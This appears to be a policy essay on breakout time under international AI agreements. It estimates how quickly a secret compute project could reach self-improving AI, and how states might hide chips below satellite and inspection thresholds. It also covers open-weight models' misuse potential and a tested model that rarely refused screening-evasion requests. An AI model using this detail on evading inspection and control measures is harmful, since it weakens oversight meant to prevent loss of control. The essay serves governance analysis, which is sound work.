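A higher limit leaves less time even if research proceeds at a steady pace, because the violator starts closer to the dangerous capability. The essay's main conclusion would therefore still hold if AI stopped speeding up research. Negotiators need to know the rate of acceleration to decide how far to lower the limit.

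There are two reasons to doubt that the acceleration will continue. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and AI help does not by itself give a company more chips (Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). To double overall progress, AI must therefore have sped up the research work by far more than double. That makes today's AI help look more impressive, but each further gain in overall speed will take more AI help.

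A September 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treats this as a balance between growing research effort and diminishing returns, measured by a number called r. Roughly, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is below 1, progress slows even after AI does all the research. If it is above 1, each improvement provides more than enough extra research effort to achieve the next. The review concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent runaway progress, though it relies on limited data and simplified models.

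It finds the evidence on compute more mixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and nobody has established whether those tests need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. If they do, better software alone could not produce runaway progress.

The shortage of chips would hurt a secret project most. METR's figure comes from a leading company that could use its huge computing capacity openly. A hidden team might have equally good AI assistants but far fewer chips for experiments, so it would probably get a smaller speed-up. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for a leading company or state that breaks the agreement openly.

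### Two endpoints at once

The "and/or" in the essay's endpoint is a problem because the two capabilities it joins require different resources. Either would be dangerous, so breakout time has to end at whichever comes first. But a violator trying to build self-improving AI needs researchers, a great many chips and months of work, while a small group planning a biological attack needs a copy of a finished model, a few chips to run it, and a laboratory.

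The essay's two remedies work mainly on the first violator. A cap on chips hardly affects a group that doesn't need to train a large model, and deleting GPT-6 would not remove an open-weight model that the group has already downloaded. If that model gives enough help, the breakout time to the biological endpoint is zero, apart from the group's own laboratory work, and no limit on future models can lengthen it. A clock that combined the biological and self-improving AI endpoints would then show that the pause had failed on its first day, even if self-improving AI were still years away.

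The author also uses two different endpoints for loss of control. Early in the essay, the danger is a system that could take control from humans on its own. When the essay sets its target of two to three years, the danger is a system that can fully improve itself. Self-improvement would probably come earlier, so using it as the endpoint makes the limit stricter. That choice is defensible, but a government that had agreed to stay two years away from an AI takeover might not expect to have to delete models that are further than that from a takeover but within two years of full self-improvement.

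### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models set the starting point for small groups and limit what deletion can achieve against states. The essay puts them six to eight months behind the frontier. Most measurements of general ability from 2026 show a smaller gap.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed-weight model with the same score. Several major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the leading open-weight one, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

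Other general measures fall in the same range. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average gap of four months since January, slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap is larger for some skills. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months by October. The two studies used different tests, so the gap may not have widened. But AISI had warned that its result did not show whether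 open models would match the large jump that private models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. Outsiders can only compare released models, so the gap to the best models that companies keep in-house is larger than any of these figures.

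The essay's figure of six to eight months is too high for general ability on public tests and about right for cyber skills. The difference matters for the plan to delete weights, because a violator would then start from the best open model. Adding six to eight months to the essay's estimate of one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, while adding three to four months gives 15 to 28. The target is 24 to 36 months, so deletion alone would probably fall short, and limits on chips would have to add the remaining months.

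### The misuse clock

Small groups do not sign treaties, so if an agreement restricts dangerous models, the party that breaks it is the developer that releases the weights or the state that fails to protect them. The group that uses the model is still the violator whose progress matters. Its breakout time is the wait until it can get a capable enough model plus the time it needs to carry out the rest of its plan.

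When a private model becomes capable enough, a group that relies on open weights must still wait for an open model to catch up. At recent rates, that takes two to seven months for most skills. AISI calls this interval preparation time, because defenders can use the best private models to fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. Stealing the private model's weights removes the wait, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want states to help protect weights. An agreement that also stopped developers from training better open models could make the wait much longer.

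Private developers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and ban customers. These safeguards matter because the developers' models already contain a lot of biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest model as highly capable in biology, though not clearly better than earlier ones. An early version, tested with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

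Those protections do not last once the weights are public. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it only a few months behind leading private models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Developers can instead try to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds that this works on specialised protein models, but that further training may undo it.

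For some cyberattacks, the breakout time for misuse has already passed. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading private model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as the slightly older Opus 4.5 before stalling. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows what an attacker can do against weak targets.

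The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. In August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, it still did worse than o3, a private model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Open models have improved a lot since then. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scores 141 and o3 scores 147, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152. However, general ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology.

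In a small comparison from September, a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on one harmless laboratory question (bede.im, 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology*). The two best open-weight reports scored 85% and Claude Opus 5's scored 75%. A single question proves little, but the result gives no sign that open models are months behind at explaining laboratory methods.

None of these tests shows that an open model would be enough for a small group to build a mass-casualty weapon. The group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test does not measure how long it would take to acquire them. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government institutes take the possibility seriously. For biology, nobody can confidently rule out that the breakout time has already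 passed.

### The loss-of-control clock

For loss of control, the violator could be any state or company with enough chips. A talk on a proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere no matter who built it. A project in an allied country, or in one that never signed, would therefore count as much as a rival's. The starting point is the violator's best model, which may be more capable than any it has released.

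One of several possible endpoints is AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, at least one company has already reached it, so negotiators who chose that endpoint would have no breakout time to protect.

A later endpoint is what Lifland and colleagues call a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, the post's forecasters all expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Before the report, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

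"Some point in 2027" is between one and 13 months from early December 2026. That is shorter than the one to two years in the LessWrong essay, but it applies to a leading company working at full speed. A hidden project would have fewer chips and often a weaker starting model.

Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be the latest endpoint and give the longest breakout time, but it may be the worst choice. If r is above 1, the last part of development could be very fast, and a government might have to stop a project whose AI researchers were already better than the government's own experts. The superhuman researcher is a more useful endpoint because other parties could still stop the project at that stage.

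### The race clock

In a race, the violator is a state, and the endpoint is a lead that its rivals cannot counter. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of such a lead. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by suddenly destroying their infrastructure with an AI cyberweapon. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every submarine or stopping every missile. Subnuclear dominance would probably come first, so a cautious negotiator would measure breakout time to that point.

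This endpoint depends on the rival's capabilities, so each state has its own breakout time. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead of 18 months would be decisive, and that a violator gains a month for every month its rival obeys a freeze. The United States would need 11 months to reach a decisive lead. China would need 25 months, seven to catch up and 18 to gain the lead. Under the same freeze, China would therefore have less than half as much warning of an American violation as the United States would have of a Chinese one. If the gap is only three months, as the figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest, the breakout times are 15 months for the United States and 21 for China.

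China's leaders may care about this difference more than about the average. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the example, letting China catch up before the freeze would give both states a breakout time of 18 months, but an American government might see that as what it wanted to prevent.

Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development in place of a race, runs into this problem. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States and China could both fear losing control and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Friedman thinks Washington would probably reject Plan A because it would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal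 that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

Friedman's objection also explains why a state may accept a loss-of-control clock but reject a race clock for the same limits. A seven-month gap makes little difference to whether humanity loses control of AI, but it may determine which government feels safe.

### The three clocks compared

| Treaty aim | Violator | Starting point | Endpoint | Has the clock run out? |
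|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | A small group, usually outside the agreement | The best open-weight model, or stolen weights | Enough help to carry out a mass-casualty attack | Yes for some cyberattacks on weak targets; uncertain for biological weapons |
| Prevent loss of control | Any state or company with enough chips | Its best model, including unreleased ones, and its chips | Self-improving AI, or superintelligence as a later endpoint | No for self-improving AI; probably yes if the endpoint is AI that dramatically speeds up research |
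| Prevent a destabilising race | The United States or China | Its own models and chips, compared with its rival's | A lead that the rival cannot answer | Probably not, since public models are only months apart |

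## Calculating how fast a hidden AI project could move

A state that breaks an agreement in secret can use only the chips it has hidden. Its breakout time depends mainly on how much compute it needs to reach the endpoint, how much the hidden chips can supply in a year, and how quickly better methods reduce the amount needed. The formula is almost as simple as the one for Iran's centrifuges, but its inputs are much less certain.

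### The formula

Let R be the FLOP needed to reach the endpoint with today's methods, and let C be the FLOP that the hidden chips can perform in a year. If methods stand still:

breakout time = R / C

This is the same division that gave Iran's breakout time, with FLOP in place of SWU. The work needed to enrich uranium doesn't change over time, but algorithmic progress keeps reducing R.

Suppose that methods improve steadily at a rate g, so that after t years each FLOP achieves as much as e^(gt) FLOP did at the start. If efficiency triples every year, then e^g = 3 and g = ln 3, or about 1.1. In a short time dt, the project does C × e^(gt) × dt of work, measured in FLOP at the starting efficiency. Adding this up from the start to time T gives:

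work done = C × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The project reaches the endpoint when the work done equals R. Solving for T gives:

breakout time = ln(1 + gR/C) / g

When g is close to zero, the result is close to R/C. When efficiency triples every year, a project does 1.8 years' worth of work (at the starting efficiency) in its first year, 5.5 in its second and 16.4 in its third. In three years it can finish a task that would take almost 24 years with fixed methods.

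Forecasters have used similar reasoning to predict when AI will match humans. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, uses the term "effective compute" for software efficiency multiplied by physical compute. Its framework and the breakout formula both assume that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up today's approach. A sudden leap in methods would invalidate that assumption.

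### Putting in the numbers

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same peak speed, and *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes the same 40%.

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of published models to estimate how much of their improvement was not due to extra compute. Barnett uses the same figure.

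R is the hardest number to choose, because nobody knows how much compute training a self-improving AI would take. Two round figures, 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP, cover a useful range. Berg and Ho estimate that the largest training run known in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year, the largest today is around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The lower figure would then be about a third of today's largest run, so it matters mainly for an agreement that rolls AI back. The higher figure would be about 30 times today's largest run. Berg and Ho estimate that the United States could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if its government pooled the country's chips.

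The table gives breakout times for both endpoints, first with fixed methods and then with efficiency tripling every year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^27 FLOP, fixed methods | 10^27 FLOP, tripling | 10^29 FLOP, fixed methods | 10^29 FLOP, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.1 years | 792 years | 6.2 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 6.8 months | 79 years | 4.1 years |
| 500,000 | 1.9 months | 1.8 months | 15.8 years | 2.7 years |
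| 1.5 million | 19 days | 19 days | 5.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 million | 10 days | 10 days | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

Algorithmic progress makes little difference to a project that can finish within weeks, but it greatly shortens one that would otherwise take decades. It also makes the number of hidden chips matter less. With a tenth as many chips, a project takes ten times as long if its methods stay fixed, but at most 2.1 years longer if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, because waiting that long for better methods makes up for the shortage.

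The same is true of mistakes about R, since a tenfold error shifts the answer by at most 2.1 years. That is reassuring because such estimates have been wrong before. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted, based on the computing power of the human brain, that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Still, an error of two years is large when the breakout time is less than three years.

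### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the project's engineers can add every improvement to a training run already under way without losing any earlier work. In practice, many choices are hard to change once a run has started. If the project instead has to fix its methods on the first day of a single run, its best plan is to wait for better methods and then train for 1/g years, or about 11 months. With 10,000 chips and the lower endpoint, it would wait two years before training and take 2.9 years in total instead of 2.1. With 500,000 chips and the higher endpoint, it would take 3.5 years in total instead of 2.7.

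It also assumes that all the chips work from the first day and that the project spends no chip time on experiments. Berg and Ho point out that developers who scale up a lot have to run smaller trials first, which take time however many chips are available. They suggest this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The shortest times in the table are therefore unrealistic. A project with 1.5 million chips might do 10^27 FLOP in 19 days, but it would spend much longer preparing.

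Some of the other simplifications make the estimate too long. A violator that starts with a capable model doesn't have to repeat all the work that went into it. If that model accounts for half the compute needed for the higher endpoint, the 500,000-chip project finishes in 2.1 years, about seven months sooner. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones shortens the project by the same amount, if it doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, as Berg and Ho assume.

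Chips also wear out, and a hidden project may be unable to replace them. There are no good public estimates of how quickly this happens. If chips fail at random after an average of five years, the 500,000-chip project needs about three years instead of 2.7. Wear matters much more if methods do not improve. The 10,000-chip project would then never reach even the lower endpoint, because that takes 7.9 years of work from every chip and the chips would average only five before failing.

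These corrections mostly change the answer by months. The assumption that efficiency triples every year for a secret team matters far more.

### How many chips a state could hide

The range of 10,000 to 500,000 chips comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose staff drafted the agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. In a post defending the draft, the researcher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones, but writes that "Nobody knows" how many they would miss and offers the range as a guess. A state might hide chips before the agreement takes effect. It might also buy large numbers of gaming chips and modify them, though the researcher thinks inspectors would probably notice that.

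Estimates of chip smuggling provide a rough check on the guess. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China and more than the top of MIRI's range. Inspectors could still find many of these chips if they are running in ordinary data centres. But the estimate shows that large numbers of chips can cross borders without official records. MIRI's upper figure therefore looks more like a realistic planning assumption than a worst case.

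The other widely discussed estimate is part of Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips.

Alexander's post applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and later to China's, so it is unclear which total the missing 1.5% is a share of. In a discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author gives the secret Chinese project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is about 0.25% of the world total, whereas 1.5% would be about three million.

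One way to reconcile the figures is to read the 1.5% as a share of China's chips. China would then need to have about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total. That share is plausible. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In July 2026, a New York Times article quoted by Chip Briefing's *Weekly* used Epoch AI data to put the world total at about 20 million AI chips, doubling every nine months. If those are H100-equivalents, the world had almost 12 million at the end of 2025, and China's share was about a sixth.

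However, the scenario's Covert Project Supplement uses the world total. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the supplement's estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began a year before the deal. Of 200 million chips, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million, and a reply adds that this figure doesn't account for the chance of detection. The 98.5% may be a cautious version of the top of the range, 1.4%.

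The scenario's 500,000-chip project is a third the size of the median project in the supplement's estimate. With the higher endpoint and efficiency tripling every year, the median project would need 1.7 years, compared with 2.7 years for the scenario's project.

### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% would need "north of a decade" to become decisively dangerous. One reader asked why the secret Chinese project in one branch of the scenario should take "10+ years to do 1 year of work". The reader noted that the agreement starts in 2030, but the project doesn't match top human experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until about 2044. Without the agreement, the leading companies would have needed only about another year.

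One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million chips would be used for AI research and development when the agreement stopped the race, 200 times as many as the secret project has. The author said the result also depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks to the secret project.

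The first part of that reply implies a higher target than 10^29 FLOP. If the secret project has to match a year's work by 100 million chips, R is about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. The project would need 200 years with fixed methods, but only 4.9 years if efficiency still triples every year. A shortage of chips can therefore account for the extra decade only if methods also improve much more slowly.

The authors do seem to expect slower progress. In the same discussion, one author imagines a secret project with 100,000 chips in a world that has dismantled its chip factories. Between 2030 and 2040, the project makes "an OOM or two" of algorithmic progress, a 10-fold to 100-fold gain, which is only 1.26-fold to 1.58-fold a year. The table applies these rates to the 500,000-chip project. It also includes half the usual rate, because one critic in the discussion doubts that regulators could slow progress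 by more than a factor of two.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Endpoint of 10^29 FLOP | Endpoint of one year's work by 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.73-fold (half the usual rate) | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.58-fold (100 times in a decade) | 4.6 years | 9.8 years |
| 1.26-fold (10 times in a decade) | 6.7 years | 16.7 years |

Plan A's 13 or 14 years falls between the last two figures in the right-hand column. The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model of AI progress, so this comparison only shows the kind of assumptions that can produce such a long delay. It takes both the distant endpoint and the slow progress to produce one.

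The distant endpoint probably overstates how much work a violator must match. The 100 million chips would belong to many companies that duplicate each other's work, and a violator has to match only the most successful one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group's earlier scenario, projected that each of the largest two or three companies would have 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the secret project has to match a year's work by 20 million chips, it would need six to ten years at the two slow rates, and 3.5 years if efficiency triples.

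The slow progress depends on how the agreement treats research. Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, so a secret team could read nearly all of them. This requirement is meant to make companies invest less in finding better methods, since rivals could copy them at once. Plan A also calls for regulators to restrict research, and for most permitted progress to come from adding chips in monitored data centres, which a secret team can't copy. According to a commenter, a Plan A co-author has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness alone might not slow research enough.

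The critic who doubts this describes a regulator with 200 staff trying to decide whether an Indian company's published method for making its AI "smoother" has also made it smarter. In this example, other companies copy the method before anyone is sure. They argue that governments are much better at controlling chips and factories, which are physical objects. If regulators can only halve the rate, the secret project reaches 10^29 FLOP in 4.1 years and the most distant endpoint in under nine years.

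### Whether methods improve as fast for a small project

The threefold rate applies to an industry whose training runs were growing every year. A secret project has roughly the same chips throughout, and some evidence suggests that this would slow its progress even if it could read everyone else's research.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why language models became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other innovations from the literature,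 the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100 times for small models.

Much of the difference comes from improvements that help more in larger training runs. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer, together with a better balance between model size and training data, accounts for 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

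A 100-fold gain over those 11 years works out to about 1.5-fold a year, close to the faster of the two rates implied by Plan A. The full 22,000-fold gain works out to 2.5-fold a year, slightly below the usual threefold figure. At 1.5-fold a year, a project with 500,000 chips would need 4.9 years to reach 10^29 FLOP.

However, a hidden project would be much larger than these experiments. The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months. A secret team could use the Transformer and every other known improvement that works at that scale. It would miss only future improvements that need even larger runs, and nobody knows how important those will be.

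The evidence that scale matters is also contested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether newer methods improve more steeply with scale and found a negligible effect. However, it relied on published results, in which newer models were usually also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues could separate the two by experiment, but they had to extrapolate from tiny models to enormous ones. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the threefold rate applies to everyone, but it is a weak basis for choosing a different rate.

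*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. A secret project with a fixed number of chips would then soon stop benefiting from new methods, and its breakout time would approach the fixed-methods figure of 15.8 years for 500,000 chips and 10^29 FLOP. But the paper also suggests another explanation for the experimental results, that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning larger runs. A team that expected to stay at one size might look for and find different methods.

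Measured rates could also be too low for an endpoint that nobody has reached. Researchers usually measure progress by tracking how much less compute is needed for something AI can already do. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, argues that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach the new capability, so the first method that makes it practical is a huge gain in efficiency.

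### Whether a shortage of chips slows research

A secret team that could not rely on published methods would have to invent its own. The best evidence so far suggests that having few chips for experiments wouldn't slow the team much.

Barnett, also a researcher at MIRI, collected 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much compute each took to develop. About two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips, and a single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

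Developing some innovations requires many chips at once, even if it takes little computation. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. The hidden projects discussed here would have far more.

In Barnett's sample, the hardware used to develop an algorithmic innovation roughly doubled each year, and the FLOP grew about 2.5-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Even the smallest project in MIRI's range, with 10,000 chips, could do that much computation in about three days. If 30 ideas failed for each one that worked, and each failure used as much compute as a success, the project would still find a useful innovation every three months. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

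The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that researchers built on, and most of the later tests that show whether an idea works in large models. It also covers only published methods for the first phase of training, although developers now gain a lot from later phases. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and a team short of chips could use less by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

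The lack of large-scale tests is the most serious of these problems. MIRI's researcher, who cites Barnett's results as grounds for pessimism about chip controls, notes that many ideas have to be tested in large runs. The proposed agreement would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips, so a secret team would have to do its large tests on its own chips. That would be an obstacle for a team with a few hundred chips, but less of one for a team with 500,000, about as many as a leading AI company had in March 2025, according to AI 2027. Such companies were improving their methods quickly at the time, although they could also draw on each other's published work and kept buying more chips.

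Researchers may be harder for a secret project to get than chips. The MIRI researcher gives what they call a gut estimate that without the top 500 researchers, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If a secret team faced the same slowdown, a 500,000-chip project would need 5.2 years to reach 10^29 FLOP instead of 2.7. The estimate assumes that humans still do the important work, which METR's report on Anthropic makes doubtful. If AI assistants let a secret team improve its algorithms at twice the usual rate, the same project would need only 1.6 years.

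The evidence supports assuming that efficiency grows somewhat slower than threefold a year in a secret project, but it gives little support to the slowest rate implied by Plan A. The assumed rate also affects how much breakout time an agreement gains from finding hidden chips. Suppose that inspectors find 90% of a stock of 500,000 hidden chips before the project starts, and that the endpoint is 10^29 FLOP. Finding those chips raises breakout time from 2.7 years to 4.7 if efficiency triples every year, and from 4.9 years to 10.3 if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

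## Setting breakout time against detection and response

If methods keep improving threefold a year, a hidden project with 500,000 chips would need about 2.7 years to reach an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP. Whether that is long enough depends on how much of it would be left after detection and response, so even if two agreements have the same breakout time, one can be much safer than the other.

### Two agreements with the same breakout time

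Suppose two draft agreements each have a breakout time of 18 months. The first permits only fairly weak models, but it lets states keep their data centres running while power meters and resident inspectors monitor them. The fastest way to break it is to take over a declared data centre, which inspectors would report within a month. The parties have agreed in advance how to respond, and responding would take them four months.

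The second agreement permits stronger models but requires states to scrap most of their chips. The fastest way to break it is a secret project using chips that inspectors missed. Other parties need 14 months to find the project and another six to respond, because they planned no response in advance.

A secret project is also possible under the first agreement. It would start from a weaker model and take 30 months, but other parties might need 22 months to find it.

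| Violation | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement, declared data centre | 18 months | 1 month | 4 months | 13 months |
| First agreement, secret project | 30 months | 22 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second agreement, secret project | 18 months | 14 months | 6 months | −2 months |

The first agreement is safer, but its true margin is four months, because a sensible violator would choose the secret project even though it takes a year longer. Negotiators have to calculate the margin for every way of breaking an agreement and plan for the smallest. The one-year figure for Iran had the same weakness, since it applied only if Iran used plants that inspectors already knew about.

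A planned end date limits the damage from a missed violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that pauses while a follower secretly carries on. The leader stays exposed until it has detected the violation and restarted its own programme, or until the pause ends, whichever comes first. So a violator that starts two months before the end gets a head start of at most two months. In Gan's illustrative example, the follower begins six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the violation begins early in a long pause, the leader therefore has 12 months to detect it and restart.

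### Why hidden chips are the weak point

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Inspectors have to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

They then sort the measures in eight published proposals, including MIRI's draft agreement and Scher and Thiergart's survey, by the problem each measure addresses. They count 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored sites, 11 for new chips and eight for finding hidden chips. Seven of the eight proposals include sending inspectors to data centres, and two have no method for finding hidden chips.

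Koopmanschap and Barten also ask which controls would fail first if a violation needed less compute. Controls on monitored sites would still work well, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Controls on new chips would also still work, because few companies can make the essential parts. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. If simpler chips became good enough, a state might be able to build a secret chip factory, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

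The search for hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. The stricter the agreement, the smaller the sites inspectors must find. Four of the eight proposals ban training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s could complete a run at the lower limit in about nine and a half months. A run at the higher limit would need 100,000 H100s to finish in the same time. Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to look for sites a thousandth of the size.

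According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings that small, while smaller sites can use the kind found on hospitals and hotels. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to show where detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

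Public information leaves large gaps in what is known about where AI chips are and who owns them. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites of about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (15%). It looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Owners are easier to trace than sites, and Epoch AI has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

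Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is twice the upper end of MIRI's range for how many chips inspectors might miss.

A state that deliberately hides its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. A project with 500,000 chips would need five sites of 100,000 or 50 sites of 10,000. Smaller sites are harder to spot, but having more of them gives investigators more chances. If each site independently had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, investigators would have a 23% chance of finding at least one of five sites and a 92% chance of finding at least one of 50.

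Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about detecting small sites. With cooling, 16 H100s use about as much electricity as 20 American households, and they use it day and night. Few businesses have such a steady load, so a site with its own meter would usually stand out in a utility's records.

Utilities have found smaller loads this way. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16 chips would need. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at around 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% after comparing readings from different parts of its network.

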